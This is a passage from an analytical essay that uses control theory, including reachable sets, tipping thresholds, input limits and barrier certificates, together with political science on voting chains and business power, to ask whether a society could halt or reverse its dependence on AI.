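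| Who sets the rule aside | Can both be stopped in year 1? | Can both be stopped in year 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, although everyone wants a halt | No | No |
| Country A, while B follows the rule | No | Yes |
| Country A, while B may do anything | Possibly, but A cannot ensure it | Possibly, but A cannot ensure it |
| Both countries together | Yes | Yes |

Whether a majority of voters can bring about a halt depends on which row describes them. If voters in A can only elect governments that follow the rule, the top row describes them. If they can order their government to stop by referendum, much as voters in Matsusaka's sample could repeal laws, they have the same power as A's government in the second and third rows.

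Adding countries makes the problem much harder. Suppose there are ten, and each will stop only if all nine others were stopped the year before. One country acting alone can no longer get the others to stop, however long it waits, because each of them still sees eight running. Eight countries would also fail, since the remaining two would each see the other running. Nine countries would have to stop together and stay stopped for two years. A less demanding rule, such as stopping once half the others had stopped, would require fewer countries to move first.

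### Possible, likely or guaranteed

B's decision is part of the input when A and B act together, but when only A decides to act, it is a *disturbance*. Control theorists use this term for whatever the actor does not choose, such as the weather outside a house. How much the actor can achieve depends on the assumptions made about the disturbance.

An outcome is possible if some course of action would bring it about under at least one disturbance that might occur, and guaranteed if a single course of action would bring it about under all of them. The strict condition in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) requires a single control that, under every disturbance, brings the system to the target before the deadline and keeps it out of unsafe states until it gets there. Bansal and colleagues treat the disturbance as an opponent in a game, which represents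 the worst of the possible disturbances rather than a real adversary.

Most political claims fall between these extremes. Suppose A stops permanently, and each year from year 2 onwards B has an 80% chance of following the rule and stopping for that year. Otherwise B carries on. The chance that both are stopped in at least one of years 2 and 3 is 1 − 0.2², or 96%, but the chance that both are stopped in year 3 itself is only 80%. At a 90% threshold, a halt *by* year 3 is therefore reachable, but a halt *in* year 3 is not. Neither becomes certain, however many years are allowed.

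Heitzig and colleagues count a target as stably reachable only if small disturbances along the way cannot put it out of reach. This requirement is stronger than possibility but weaker than a guarantee against every disturbance. A plan for a halt that would collapse if one inspector made a mistake or one government wavered for a week would not meet it, although the plan might succeed with luck.

Whether A sees B's decision first also affects what A can guarantee. Suppose A aims to be running whenever B is running and stopped whenever B is stopped. If A learns B's decision before making its own, it can guarantee this by copying B. If they decide at the same moment, A cannot guarantee it, even with the same options and input limit.

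## Three models in which small shifts are tracked and a large change is out of reach

We can write equations for an imaginary society and use them to calculate both its local responsiveness and its reachable set. Three of the imaginary societies below respond steadily to small shifts, but each has a large change it cannot make. A fourth does not respond to small shifts but can make any change. None of these societies is based on data, and we chose the numbers only to keep the arithmetic easy.

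### Limited authority

Suppose companies bring AI into new workplaces at a pace of 100 points a year on some index, and the government slows them down when people want it to. If people want the pace to be p points slower, it falls by

10 × tanh(p ÷ 10)

points. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, almost equals its argument near zero and then levels off just below 1.

| Slowdown people want | Slowdown they get | Resulting pace |
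|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 95.4 |
| 20 | 9.6 | 90.4 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 90.0 |

Local responsiveness is 1, the same as for a government that does exactly what people want. But if everyone wanted companies to stop bringing AI into new workplaces, the pace of adoption would fall by only a tenth.

A neighbouring country might follow the same formula with 100 in place of both 10s. If people wish for a slowdown of 3 points, they get 2.9 in the first country and 3.0 in the neighbour, a difference too small for any survey to detect. If they wish for 100 points, they get 10 in the first country and 76 in the neighbour. A researcher with perfect data could detect the slight bend in the curve, but could infer the limit from it only if they knew the curve was a tanh. If the government instead did exactly as people wished up to 10 points and then went no further, there would be no bend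 to detect below the limit.

Sontag's *Mathematical Control Theory* (1998) gives a simple example of such a limit. The state follows dx/dt = −x + u, and the input u must stay between −1 and 1. No schedule of inputs leads from x = 0 to x = 2, because x falls whenever it is above 1, even at the largest permitted input. The system would still pass the standard test for controllability, which assumes that inputs have no limit.

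It also matters whether the limit applies to the size of a change or to its speed. Suppose the tanh formula gave the slowdown achieved each year, and these slowdowns added up. The first year would look the same as before, but a public that kept wanting a complete stop would have one after ten years. Sontag uses tanh this way, to cap how fast each part of a system can change. He proves that, under a mild condition, such a system can still get from any state to any other if its inputs have no limit. A cap on speed alone therefore delays outcomes without ruling them out, and a researcher with one year of data could not tell which kind of cap a country had.

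### Two stable states

The country that drifted towards either 10% or 90% AI office work had two arrangements that could sustain themselves. A simple equation with this property is

dx/dt = x − x³ + u

where AI does most of the work at x = 1 and people do most of it at x = −1. With no input, x drifts to 1 from anywhere above zero and to −1 from anywhere below. A negative u pushes towards work by people.

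Suppose the country starts at x = 1. A push of 0.02 towards people moves x to 0.99, where the drift back balances the push. In general, x settles where u = x³ − x. Near x = 1, x³ − x changes twice as fast as x, so x changes by ½ for each unit of u. Local responsiveness is therefore ½ over any horizon long enough for x to settle, about three time units.

To reach −1, a push has to overcome the drift back towards 1 everywhere along the way. That drift is x − x³, which peaks at 0.385 when x is about 0.58. The input is limited to 0.3, so it can't push the country past that peak. Whatever the schedule of inputs, x stays between about 0.79 and 1.13.

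| Constant push towards people | Where x goes | Time to reach −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Settles at 0.79 | Never |
| 0.39 | Crosses over | 33 |
| 0.40 | Crosses over | 19 |
| 0.50 | Crosses over | 6.3 |

Local responsiveness at the start is ½ no matter which of these pushes is the largest the country can manage, so even a perfect measurement of it would give no information about which row describes the country.

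Linear extrapolation from the response of ½ per unit suggests that moving x from 1 to −1 takes a push of 4, but a push of 0.4 is enough. In the limited-authority model, the same method would wrongly suggest that a complete stop is easy. Extrapolation from small changes can therefore exaggerate or understate what a society can do.

Whether a country can reach −1 depends on its horizon as well as its limit on the push. With a push of 0.4, x spends most of the crossing near 0.58, where the push exceeds the drift by only 0.015. After 10 time units, x is still at 0.55, so a country with that limit and a horizon of 10 cannot reach −1 either.

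*Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (Enache, Kozak and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for how long a push past such a threshold must last before a system tips for good. When a constant push exceeds the threshold only slightly, the time is inversely proportional to the square root of the excess, so quadrupling the excess halves the time. When the excess is large, the time becomes inversely proportional to the excess. For a push of 0.4 in the model above, the formula gives 17.0 time units, close to the 17.3 from solving the full equation.

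After 17.3 units, x has passed zero and will continue to −1 without any further push. If the country stopped pushing after 17 units, x would return to 1. Enache and colleagues have in mind systems that people would rather not tip, such as ice sheets, and they call a push "safe" if the system returns to where it began. A country that wants to leave its present state needs a push that is not safe in this sense.

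*A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) considers linked systems in which change in a slow system temporarily pushes a fast one past its threshold, and derives a condition for the fast one to return.

The country becomes more responsive as it approaches the point where it would tip, so rising responsiveness is one clue that a threshold is near. At x = 0.79, a small extra push moves the resting state by about 1.2 times the size of the push, more than twice as much as at the start. The clue is easy to misread, because someone who took high responsiveness as a sign that people were firmly in control would be most confident just before people lost control over that change.

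### A lake that stays murky

Ecologists have studied a real system of this kind, the shallow lake. Phosphorus from farms and sewage feeds algae, and above a certain level the lake turns from clear to murky. Singh, Quinn and colleagues (2018), in *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques*, use a standard model in which the phosphorus X in the next period is

X − bX + X^q ÷ (1 + X^q) + a

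In the equation, a is new pollution, bX is the phosphorus the lake loses, and the fraction is the phosphorus that returns from the sediment. If b is 0.4 and q is 2, for example, a lake with no new pollution can settle at a phosphorus level of 0 or 2, and the threshold between them is 0.5. Once phosphorus has passed 0.5, it keeps rising towards 2 even if people cut new pollution to zero, which is the most they can cut.

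The murky lake still responds to small changes. With pollution of 0.02, its phosphorus level settles at about 2.08, and ending the pollution lowers it to 2. Near zero pollution, a small cut lowers phosphorus by about four times its own size in the murky lake and two and a half times in the clear one, so the murky lake is more responsive even though it cannot recover.

Singh and colleagues tested whether four statistical methods could learn a simulated lake's threshold from noisy measurements. The methods started from guesses that overestimated how much pollution the lake could take. They learned fastest near the transition, which is late for preventing it. The test was relatively easy, since the methods were given the right equation and had to estimate only b, q and the starting phosphorus.

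Carpenter (2002) notes in *Ecological Futures* that phosphorus from sediment can delay or prevent a lake's recovery after pollution falls. He also describes experiments on whole lakes in which changing the food web, including the fish, changed the amount of algae. The food web therefore gives lake managers a second input, which the equation leaves out. A finding that an outcome is out of reach holds only for the inputs in the model, so knowing of another input is a good reason to reopen the question.

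### Runaway drift

Let x be the amount by which a country's dependence on AI exceeds what its people want, and suppose that

dx/dt = 0.2x − 0.1u

Excess dependence creates more dependence, so without any effort the excess grows by about 22% a year. The country's effort to reduce it, u, ranges from −1 to 1. Full effort (u = 1) subtracts 0.1 a year, and a negative u would increase dependence.

| Excess now | After a year of no effort | After a year of full effort | Years of full effort to reach zero |
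|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 4.6 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 11.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.50 | Never |
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.62 | Never |

A year of full effort by a government leaves the excess 0.11 lower than no effort would, whether the excess starts at 0.3, 0.6 or any other level. But at 0.5 the excess grows by 0.1 a year without effort, which full effort only just offsets, and above 0.5 it grows even under full effort. Starting from x₀ below 0.5, full effort brings the excess to zero in 5 × ln[0.5 ÷ (0.5 − x₀)] years, where ln is the natural logarithm. This time goes to infinity as x₀ approaches 0.5.

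Delay increases the effort needed for the same reason. A country with an excess of 0.3 needs 4.6 years of full effort if it starts at once, 6.6 years if it waits a year, and 11.3 years if it waits two. After a little more than two and a half years of waiting, the excess passes 0.5 and even full effort can't reduce it. Half the effort for twice as long would not work either, because at 0.3 it removes 0.05 a year while the excess grows by 0.06.

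Sontag proves a general result about limited inputs that covers both this model and his example of the journey from 0 to 2. For a single state variable whose drift is proportional to its distance from zero, it comes to this:

- If the drift carries the state away from zero, some states can never get back to zero.
- If the drift carries the state towards zero, every state can get back, but some states can never be reached from zero.

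With limited inputs, such a system can go from any state to any other only if it has no drift at all.

### Stein's warning about unstable machines

Engineers have learned about runaway drift from aircraft. Gunter Stein, who designed flight controls at Honeywell, discussed it in *Respect the Unstable* (1989), the first Bode Prize Lecture. Karl Åström, a control theorist who admired the lecture, remembers that young researchers had thought only the standard tests mattered, though those tests ignore limits on inputs.

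The published version, Stein (2003), argues that a controller with a limited input can keep an unstable system stable only within a limited region. Such a system has at least one direction in which departures from the desired state grow, and larger departures grow faster. The input can push back only so hard in that direction, so a large enough departure keeps growing whatever the controller does. Stein adds that this holds whether the limit is on the size of the input or on how fast it can change.

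One of Stein's cases is the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers deliberately made it unstable, because an unstable aircraft can be lighter and more efficient. At some speeds, an uncorrected tilt of the nose would double in roughly an eighth of a second, so computers had to make the corrections. Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a stick one foot long.

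Stein simulated the X-29 aircraft with a limit on how fast its control surfaces could move, and gave it increasingly large commands. It responded in proportion to small commands, although it overshot them by about 100%. Larger commands brought the control surfaces to their maximum speed, and a command only slightly larger than those sent the simulated aircraft out of control.

The real X-29 made 374 test flights without an accident. A prototype of another unstable aircraft, the Swedish JAS 39 Gripen, crashed while landing in February 1989, after oscillations in which its controls reached their limits. Engineers redesigned the control software, but a second Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons, and only a further redesign solved the problem. Test flights well inside the stable region could not have shown the Gripen's pilots where that region ended.

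Stein also estimated that the X-29's controls could handle disturbances of up to 40 radians per second, and attributed this limit mainly to the flexing of the airframe and the speed of the computers. Grauer re-examined the estimate for NASA in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*. He confirmed the figure but traced it to the way the control software worked with the motors that move the control surfaces. The software had raised the limit from about 25. He considered Stein's method useful for insight but too imprecise for design. His corrections do not affect the argument about limited inputs, but they suggest that a limit can depend on how well people use their equipment as well as on the equipment itself.

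A stronger input enlarges the region from which a system can recover, but the region still has an edge. In the runaway model, doubling the largest possible effort moves the edge from 0.5 to 1. *Saturated feedback stabilizability to trajectories for the Schlögl parabolic equation* (2021) proves a similar result for another unstable system, which controllers can stabilise from every starting state if their input is unlimited, but not if it has a fixed limit, however high.

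### Refusing large requests

Large commands can push an unstable machine out of its stable region, so engineers sometimes restrict them. In *Design of Feedback Control Systems for Unstable Plants with Saturating Actuators*, Kapasouris, Athans and Stein (1988) propose a reference governor, a device that passes small commands on unchanged and reduces large ones so that the controls never reach their limits. An aircraft with this device would follow a pilot's small commands exactly and large ones only in part.

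To the pilot, the governor's effect would look much like limited authority. The governor makes the response range smaller than the reachable set because some of the commands it holds back would end in a crash. Similarly, if a political institution gives people less than they ask for, the reason could be a limit on what anyone can do or a rule that guards against going too far, and an observer could not tell which from outcomes alone.

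The governor cannot prevent every accident, because disturbances such as gusts of wind bypass it. Kapasouris and colleagues point out that some disturbance can always push the controls past their limits. They suggest reserving part of the input for disturbances, which leaves less for following commands.

In the runaway model, such a reserve narrows the range from which a return to zero is guaranteed. Suppose bad luck can add up to 0.02 a year to the country's excess dependence. In the worst case, full effort then exceeds bad luck by only 0.08 a year, so a return to zero is guaranteed only from below 0.4. A country at 0.45 might still return to zero, but it would need some luck.

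### A dead zone

In the opposite case, a system responds to large inputs but not to small ones. A gentle push will not move a heavy wardrobe, but a harder one can slide it anywhere in the room. Control engineers call the range of inputs that have no effect a *dead zone*.

Suppose a government ignores any wish for a slowdown of 20 points or less. Each point people want beyond 20 takes 1.25 points off the pace at which companies bring AI into new workplaces. The table compares this government with the one that had limited authority.

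| Slowdown people want | Slowdown under limited authority | Slowdown with a dead zone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 20 | 9.6 | 0 |
| 60 | 10.0 | 50 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 100 |

A researcher who studied both countries while opinion varied by a few points would report that one public controlled the pace and the other had no influence on it. If both publics came to want a complete stop, only the one reported to have no influence would get it. In that country, small shifts in opinion have no effect on the pace even though, unlike the result of a referendum, it can take any value.

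Sontag gives a subtler example in which every nonzero input has some effect. The input u acts on the system only through its cube, so an input of 0.1 has an effect of 0.001, and the slope of the effect at zero input is exactly zero. The system can still reach every state it could reach if u acted directly, because applying the cube root of any desired effect produces that effect. For example, an input of −2 produces an effect of −8.

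If the input acts through its square instead, the slope at zero is also zero, but the effect can never be negative, so some states just to one side of the starting point are out of reach. A zero slope is therefore compatible with full reach, with reach in only one direction and, if the input has no effect, with no reach.

### Facts that would settle what is reachable

In the two-state model, local responsiveness is ½ whether the input limit is 0.3 or 0.4, but −1 is reachable only with the higher limit, so responsiveness alone does not determine reach. Nor does reach alone determine responsiveness. A government that did exactly what people wanted and the government with a dead zone could both bring the pace to any level between 100 and 0, but local responsiveness is 1 for the first government and 0 for the second.

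The facts that settle reach are different in each model:

| Model | Outcome in question | Condition for reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited authority | Pace falls to zero | The largest possible slowdown is at least as large as the present pace |
| Two stable states | x reaches −1 | The input limit exceeds the strongest opposing drift, 0.385, and the horizon is long enough |
| Runaway drift | Excess returns to zero | The present excess is below the most that effort can take off in a year divided by the growth rate |
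| Dead zone | Pace falls to zero | People can want a slowdown strongly enough to get far beyond the dead zone |

A researcher can learn some of these facts from ordinary, small variations. In the runaway model, comparing years of slightly different effort would be enough to estimate the growth rate and the effect of each unit of effort, leaving only the largest possible effort unknown. In the two-state model, a researcher would learn much less from small variations, because the equation dx/dt = −2(x − 1) + u behaves almost identically to the model near x = 1 but has no threshold. The researcher would need evidence from further away, or an understanding of why the two states sustain themselves.

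Rough bounds may be enough to tell whether a country can get back to zero. Suppose we know only that the growth rate in the runaway model is between 0.15 and 0.25, and that full effort removes between 0.08 and 0.12 a year. The edge then lies between 0.08 ÷ 0.25 = 0.32 and 0.12 ÷ 0.15 = 0.8. A country can certainly get back to zero if its excess is below 0.32, and can't if it is above 0.8. Between those values, we need better estimates.

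To show that an outcome is out of reach, we need a maximum for the strength of the input and a minimum for the strength of the opposing drift. To show that it is within reach, we need the opposite bounds, a minimum for the input and a maximum for the drift.

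## Whether a long chain of small steps can reach any outcome

One objection to the imaginary societies that can make every small change but not a large one is that small changes add up. If a society can always move a little in any direction, it can make a large change by making many small ones. Suppose companies in a country bring AI into workplaces at a pace of 100 points a year. The country could slow them by one point, then by another, and after a hundred such steps they would have stopped. If this objection is right, a researcher who finds that a society is locally responsive has also found that it can reach any outcome.

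This is correct for some systems. In *Global and Local Controllability* (2014), Mello and Santos consider linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes, with no limit on inputs. If some schedule of inputs brings such a system back to zero from a small distance away, making every input a thousand times larger brings it back from a thousand times as far. This argument fails when inputs are limited, because the larger inputs may exceed the limit. Another argument for small steps works even with limited inputs.

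### The theorem

Boscain and colleagues call a system locally controllable if from every state x it can reach a full neighbourhood of x, meaning every state within some distance of x. The distance may be tiny, and it may differ from one state to another. They prove that any such system can get from every state to every other. If A(x) stands for everything the system can reach from x, given as long as it needs, the theorem is:

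If A(x) contains a neighbourhood of x for every x, then A(x) is the whole space for every x.

The space has to be connected, which means in one piece, and the equation for the rate of change has to be reasonably smooth.

Engineers had long assumed something like the claim that a long chain of small steps can reach any outcome, but it does not follow immediately from the definition of local responsiveness, because the steps can shrink. Someone who walks half the remaining distance to a wall each minute can always take another step but never arrives. Being able to reach every neighbouring state also does not guarantee a way back from any of them.

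Kupka and Sallet proved the theorem in 1983 for compact spaces, such as the surface of a sphere. Kevin Grasse extended it to other spaces in *A condition equivalent to global controllability in systems of vector fields* (1985), for inputs that switch between constant levels, and a later paper of his can be used to cover inputs that vary more freely. Boscain and colleagues' proof does not rely on Grasse's two papers, which they learned of only after presenting a first version.

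### Why the steps add up

The proof has three stages. The first shows that the system can get arbitrarily close to every state. If the set of states that it can reach from x or approach arbitrarily closely had an edge, the theorem's condition would hold at any point y on that edge, so some schedule of inputs would lead from y to a state outside the set. The system can get close enough to y that the same schedule would take it to a nearby state, also outside the set. But the set contains every state the system can reach from x, so it cannot have an edge, and in a connected space it must then contain every state. The walker's wall cannot exist in such a system, because the wall would itself be a state from which the walker could step to the other side.

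The second stage shows that the system can always return to where it started. Suppose it has gone from x to y. From y it can reach every nearby state, including those it passed through just before it arrived. It can repeat this from one of those states, and so work its way back towards x. These backward steps might shrink and stall at some state z. Boscain and colleagues show that the system could then reach z from a region of states, which they construct one dimension at a time, starting with a short curve of states that lead to z. By the first stage, the system can get from y into that region, and from there to z, so it does not stall.

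The third stage puts two states in the same group if the system can go from each to the other. Every state is in the same group as its close neighbours, because the system can reach them and get back. If there were two groups, they would have to meet somewhere, and a state where they met would have close neighbours in both, which is impossible. So there is only one group, which means the whole space is a single control set.

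### A stretch where the push is too weak

The theorem requires that a society be able to move in any direction from every state, but a measurement of responsiveness covers only the states the society was in at the time. In the model with two stable states, a country at x = 1 can move a little in either direction. Near x = 0.58, however, the upward drift is 0.385 and the input limit is 0.3, so x rises by at least 0.085 per unit of time whatever the input. The country cannot move down from any point between about 0.34 and 0.79.

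A country that set out from x = 1 in steps of a tenth would get no warning from the cost of each step:

| Target for x | Push needed to stay there | Extra push for this step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| 0.8 | 0.288 | 0.117 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.069 |
| 0.6 | 0.384 | 0.027 |

With a limit of 0.3, the country completes the first two steps but fails at the third, even though each step needs less extra push than the one before.

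The country can sometimes cross a stretch where the theorem's condition fails, because it only needs to be able to move in the direction it is going. Between −0.79 and −0.34, for example, it cannot move x up, but it can still cross this stretch on the way from 1 to −1 because the drift there is already towards −1.

### Steps that use something up

The theorem also requires that the full state be able to move in every direction, but polls and laws record only a few of its features. Caillau, Dell'Elce and colleagues (2024), in *On the Controllability of Nonlinear Systems with a Periodic Drift*, point out that being able to steer some output of a system to any value does not imply control of its full state. This difference can matter even to people who care only about the output.

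Suppose a government wants to lower the pace at which companies adopt AI, which starts at 100 points a year. Each point of change, up or down, uses up one point of public goodwill, which never recovers. The government starts with 30 points of goodwill and is willing to use at most half of what remains each year. If it uses the full half every year, the pace falls to 85 after one year, 77.5 after two, 73.75 after three and 70.03 after ten. Each year, a researcher would find that the government could still move the pace in either direction, but it will never get the pace down to 70 or below.

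This government is like the person walking towards the wall. The theorem does not apply to it because the system's state consists of both the pace and the goodwill, and goodwill can only fall. A study that tracked only the pace would not show this, however many years it covered.

Connectedness can also fail if people rule out some of the states in between. Suppose every route from one way of organising work to another passes through mass unemployment, and the country won't accept that. The states it will accept then form two separate pieces, and it may be able to move freely within each piece but can't cross from one to the other.

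### Long ways round

A clock whose hands only run forward can get from any time to any other, but moving it back by one minute takes 11 hours and 59 minutes. The clock still meets the theorem's condition, which allows the route to a neighbouring state to be any length and pass through any other states. Mello and Santos describe a similar system, in which a point circles a centre at a fixed rate and the controller can change only its distance from the centre. The point can get anywhere except the centre, but it has to go all the way round to reach a position slightly further out along the same line.

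These examples support the objector's case, because they show that a system may be able to reach every state even if it seems unable to make some small changes. Caillau and colleagues studied another case, the solar sail, which sunlight can push away from the sun but never towards it. As the craft orbits, the same push speeds it up at some points and slows it down at others. For systems whose drift repeats in this way, they give conditions under which one-sided inputs are enough to get from any state to any other.

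A society might similarly wait for a recession or an election, when a weak push would achieve more than usual. Waiting works only if the drift keeps bringing such moments back, and it is hard to see why growing dependence on AI would.

All these results allow unlimited time, so they do not show that a country can get anywhere by a deadline.

### Chains of majority votes

McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that when people vote on policies that differ in more than one respect, a chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other. Each policy in the chain beats the one before it, because a different majority can form at each vote. The chain can even end at a policy that every voter likes less than some alternative.

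The theorem does not establish how long the chain has to be. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) derived limits on its required length in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*. They represent policies as points on a plane and assume that each voter prefers whichever policy is closer to their ideal point. A median line has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line, and it marks the middle of opinion.

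If the yolk has radius r, a policy cannot win a vote against one that is more than 2r closer to the centre. Each vote can therefore move policy outwards by at most 2r. Getting close to that maximum takes proposals that swing from one side of the plane to the other, further each time. Legislatures may have rules or customs against such swings, so Feld and colleagues also consider a cap on how far each proposal may be from current policy. In their example, r is 1 and the cap is 6. Their geometry then implies that a vote can take policy from a distance d to at most √(d² + 12), which gives these minimum numbers of votes:

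| Distance from the centre | Votes needed without a cap | Votes needed with a cap of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 10 | At least 4 | At least 8 |
| From 10 to 20 | At least 5 | At least 25 |
| From 20 to 30 | At least 5 | At least 42 |

Feld and colleagues suspect, but did not prove, that with only two issues such a cap would stop all outward movement beyond some distance. Without a cap, two votes are always enough to reach any policy closer to the centre.

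Small steps are therefore a poor way to reach an extreme policy by majority vote. The public also probably isn't steering policy in these chains. They depend on someone who chooses every proposal and knows how everyone will vote, and on voters who never vote strategically to stop the chain. The model also assumes that policy doesn't drift between votes.

### Naming the barrier

The first stage of the proof implies that if there are states a society cannot even get close to, then the set of states it can reach or approach has an edge, and the theorem's condition fails at every state on that edge. Anyone who says that such an outcome is out of reach is therefore claiming that a barrier exists somewhere, and should be able to say where it is and why people cannot push through it.

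Engineers can prove that a system will never enter certain states by finding a *barrier certificate*, which is a function of the system's state. Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, uses a definition with three conditions. The function is at least zero wherever the system might start, it is never positive in the states to be avoided, and it is rising whenever it equals zero. Together, these conditions show that the system cannot reach the states to be avoided, without anyone having to calculate its path.

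In the two-state model, x − 0.58 is such a function. It is 0.42 at the start and −1.58 at x = −1. When it is zero, it rises by at least 0.085 per unit of time under every permitted input. *On Barriers in State and Input Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2013) uses the term "semipermeable" for boundaries like this one, which a system can cross in only one direction.

It would be unfair to require a barrier as proof that an outcome is out of reach if some unreachable outcomes had none. Ratschan proved that a barrier exists whenever the system would still avoid the unwanted states if its equation were slightly wrong, provided that the set of all other states is bounded and the starting states do not touch the unwanted ones. Maghenem and Ghanbarpour (2022), in *A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions*, removed the need for a bound and covered systems that can move in several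 ways from the same state, as a society can when its members choose the input. In the two-state model, the barrier still holds for any error in the drift of less than 0.085.

Without that margin for error, a system can avoid the forbidden states forever and still have no fixed, continuous barrier of the usual kind. *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (Maghenem and Sanfelice, 2022) gives a smooth example and shows that a barrier that changes over time does exist in such cases. Deadlines also call for barriers that change over time. For the household expecting guests at 8 p.m., the barrier was a temperature that rose as the evening approached.

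Nobody can write down such a function for a society, but people can make an argument of the same form. They would choose something measurable, such as the share of office work that AI does, and a level of it between the present and the outcome. They would then show that at this level the drift is stronger than anything people could do against it. Without these steps, the claim that it is too late to stop AI is not an argument of this form.

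To establish that small steps suffice, one must also show that people can keep moving in the right direction along the whole route. If their push exceeds the opposing drift by a margin of at least m everywhere on a route of length L, they will finish within a time of L ÷ m. In the two-state model with an input limit of 0.5, the margin is never below 0.115 and the distance from 1 to −1 is 2, so the crossing takes at most 17.4 time units. It actually takes 6.3, but the rough bound still shows that the outcome is reachable and roughly how long to allow.

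Some evidence could come from places that have already gone further along the same route. A society that goes first can instead compare the total push it needs to hold each new position with the largest push it could muster. In the model with a limit of 0.3, the country at x = 0.8 already needs a push of 0.288 to stay there.

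## What limits the reach of a society that depends on AI

Political scientists debated barriers to large change long before AI became a political issue. In "The Market as Prison" (1982), Charles Lindblom argued that a market economy automatically punishes many of the reforms a democracy might want. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, explains that a government cannot compel people to invest, hire or cut prices, so it has to give them reasons to. If a reform makes business less profitable, owners invest less or take their money abroad, and unemployment rises, which can happen even if nobody lobbies or makes threats.

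Farrelly asks why no government doubles the minimum wage overnight. Some voters would like it, but parties expect mass unemployment and capital flight. Smaller rises are less risky, and American states have made many as people came to want higher wages. If Lindblom is right, policy can follow opinion closely within a band, and investors' reactions determine its width. The input limit is then the strongest reform a government can sustain before unemployment forces it to retreat.

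The limit also depends on how many countries act. Farrelly notes that industry can leave a real country, but not the closed society that some philosophers of justice imagine. A country that acted alone to restrict AI might lose data centres and investors to its neighbours. If many countries acted together, investors would have fewer places to go.

### The cost of announcing a reform

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) examined this argument with a formal model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*. They concluded that, once the right taxes and transfers were in place, owners would keep investing under almost any division of consumption between themselves and wage earners. However, investment falls beforehand, while owners expect the policy but the government has not yet introduced it.

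A 40% tax on owners' personal spending illustrates the difference. An owner with $100 can spend it now or invest it at 10% and spend the proceeds next year.

| Tax | Left to spend now | Left to spend next year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $110 |
| Already in force | $60 | $66 |
| Starts next year | $100 | $66 |

If the tax is already in force, waiting still brings 10% more, so the owner has as much reason to invest as before. If the tax starts next year, waiting brings 34% less, so the owner has good reason to spend the money now.

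A society may therefore be able to live with a reform that it would struggle to introduce. A government would avoid the fall in investment if it could impose the tax without warning. Democracies usually can't do this, because parties campaign on a reform and then spend months or years passing it, which gives owners time to cut investment first. If the slump comes before the next election, voters may remove the government before the reform has taken effect.

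It is harder to guess how investors would react to an approaching halt to AI development. They would presumably stop paying for some new data centres, which is partly what supporters of a halt want. But companies might also rush to finish their largest models before the deadline.

### Business often loses

Culpepper (2015) points out in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* that scholars who stressed the state's dependence on owners of capital struggled to explain why business so often lost political battles. Newer scholars treat *structural power*, the power business has because others depend on it, as varying with circumstances. *Structural Power without the Structure*, a critique of the newer work, identifies this as one of the main differences between that work and Lindblom's approach. If structural power varies, an input limit estimated from one industry or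 decade may not apply to another.

Structural power is also hard to observe. Woll (2016) explains that politicians may anticipate a reaction and abandon a proposal before anyone has to oppose it, which political scientists call a nondecision. Gilens drew his 1,779 proposals from opinion surveys, so they leave out any reform that nobody thought worth asking about. A study of the surveyed proposals could find strong responsiveness partly because the ones most likely to hit the limit never came up.

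### Partial and full withdrawal

Dependence on AI could create a threshold even if investors did not react. An office might receive 100,000 benefit claims a month, with AI models handling 90,000 and 100 staff handling the other 10,000. With overtime the staff could handle 12,000, so the office could cut the models' share from 90% to 88% within a month if voters asked for more human judgement.

The office needs 1,000 trained staff to do without the models. If each trained person can train one more each year while doing their own job, their number doubles annually and the office has enough after four years. If it had let its staff fall to 10, it would need seven years, although it could still adjust the models' share by a fifth of a percentage point in the meantime. If nobody who knew the work remained, it would first have to find someone who could teach it.

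Skills may begin to decline before AI can do the work that requires them. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to invest less in skills that AI seems likely to replace, a process they call anticipatory disinvestment. They also describe network effects, in which opting out becomes harder as more people adopt AI. People might eventually need an AI intermediary to participate in some parts of culture, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

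These costs apply most directly to a reversal. Under a halt, the office could keep running its present models and would not need to replace them with people. But dependence can give AI companies political influence that they could use against a halt. An article in American Affairs argues that reliance on a firm's products can bias public decisions in its favour even if the firm never lobbies. For example, a minister who needs a company's models to pay benefits on time has a reason to keep that company in business.

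The best reply to the argument about dependence is that a society can prepare for withdrawal. The office could keep 300 trained people, more than it needs day to day, and could then replace the models in two years. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue partly to subsidise human work in important sectors, which could pay for such a reserve. But someone has to be willing to pay for the reserve every year, and its benefit is invisible until the office needs it.

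### Long stability and sudden change

A long period without change does not show that a threshold exists. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones followed several areas of US policy over decades. They found that policy could stay much the same for years while a small group of specialists controlled it and the public approved of it. It could change quickly once its public image worsened and opponents found courts, state governments or other congressional committees willing to take up the issue.

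Civilian nuclear power was one of their main cases. A small circle of officials, members of Congress and companies ran the programme in the 1950s, when most coverage of it was enthusiastic. By the 1970s opponents were fighting it in many places at once. Utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978, partly because of rising costs, but they kept most of the existing ones running, so the outcome was closer to a halt than a reversal.

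Baumgartner and Jones later found a similar pattern in the federal budget. Spending on most programmes changed little from year to year, but very large changes were more common than a bell curve would predict. This pattern resembles the government with a dead zone, which ignored mild wishes but could still grant extreme ones.

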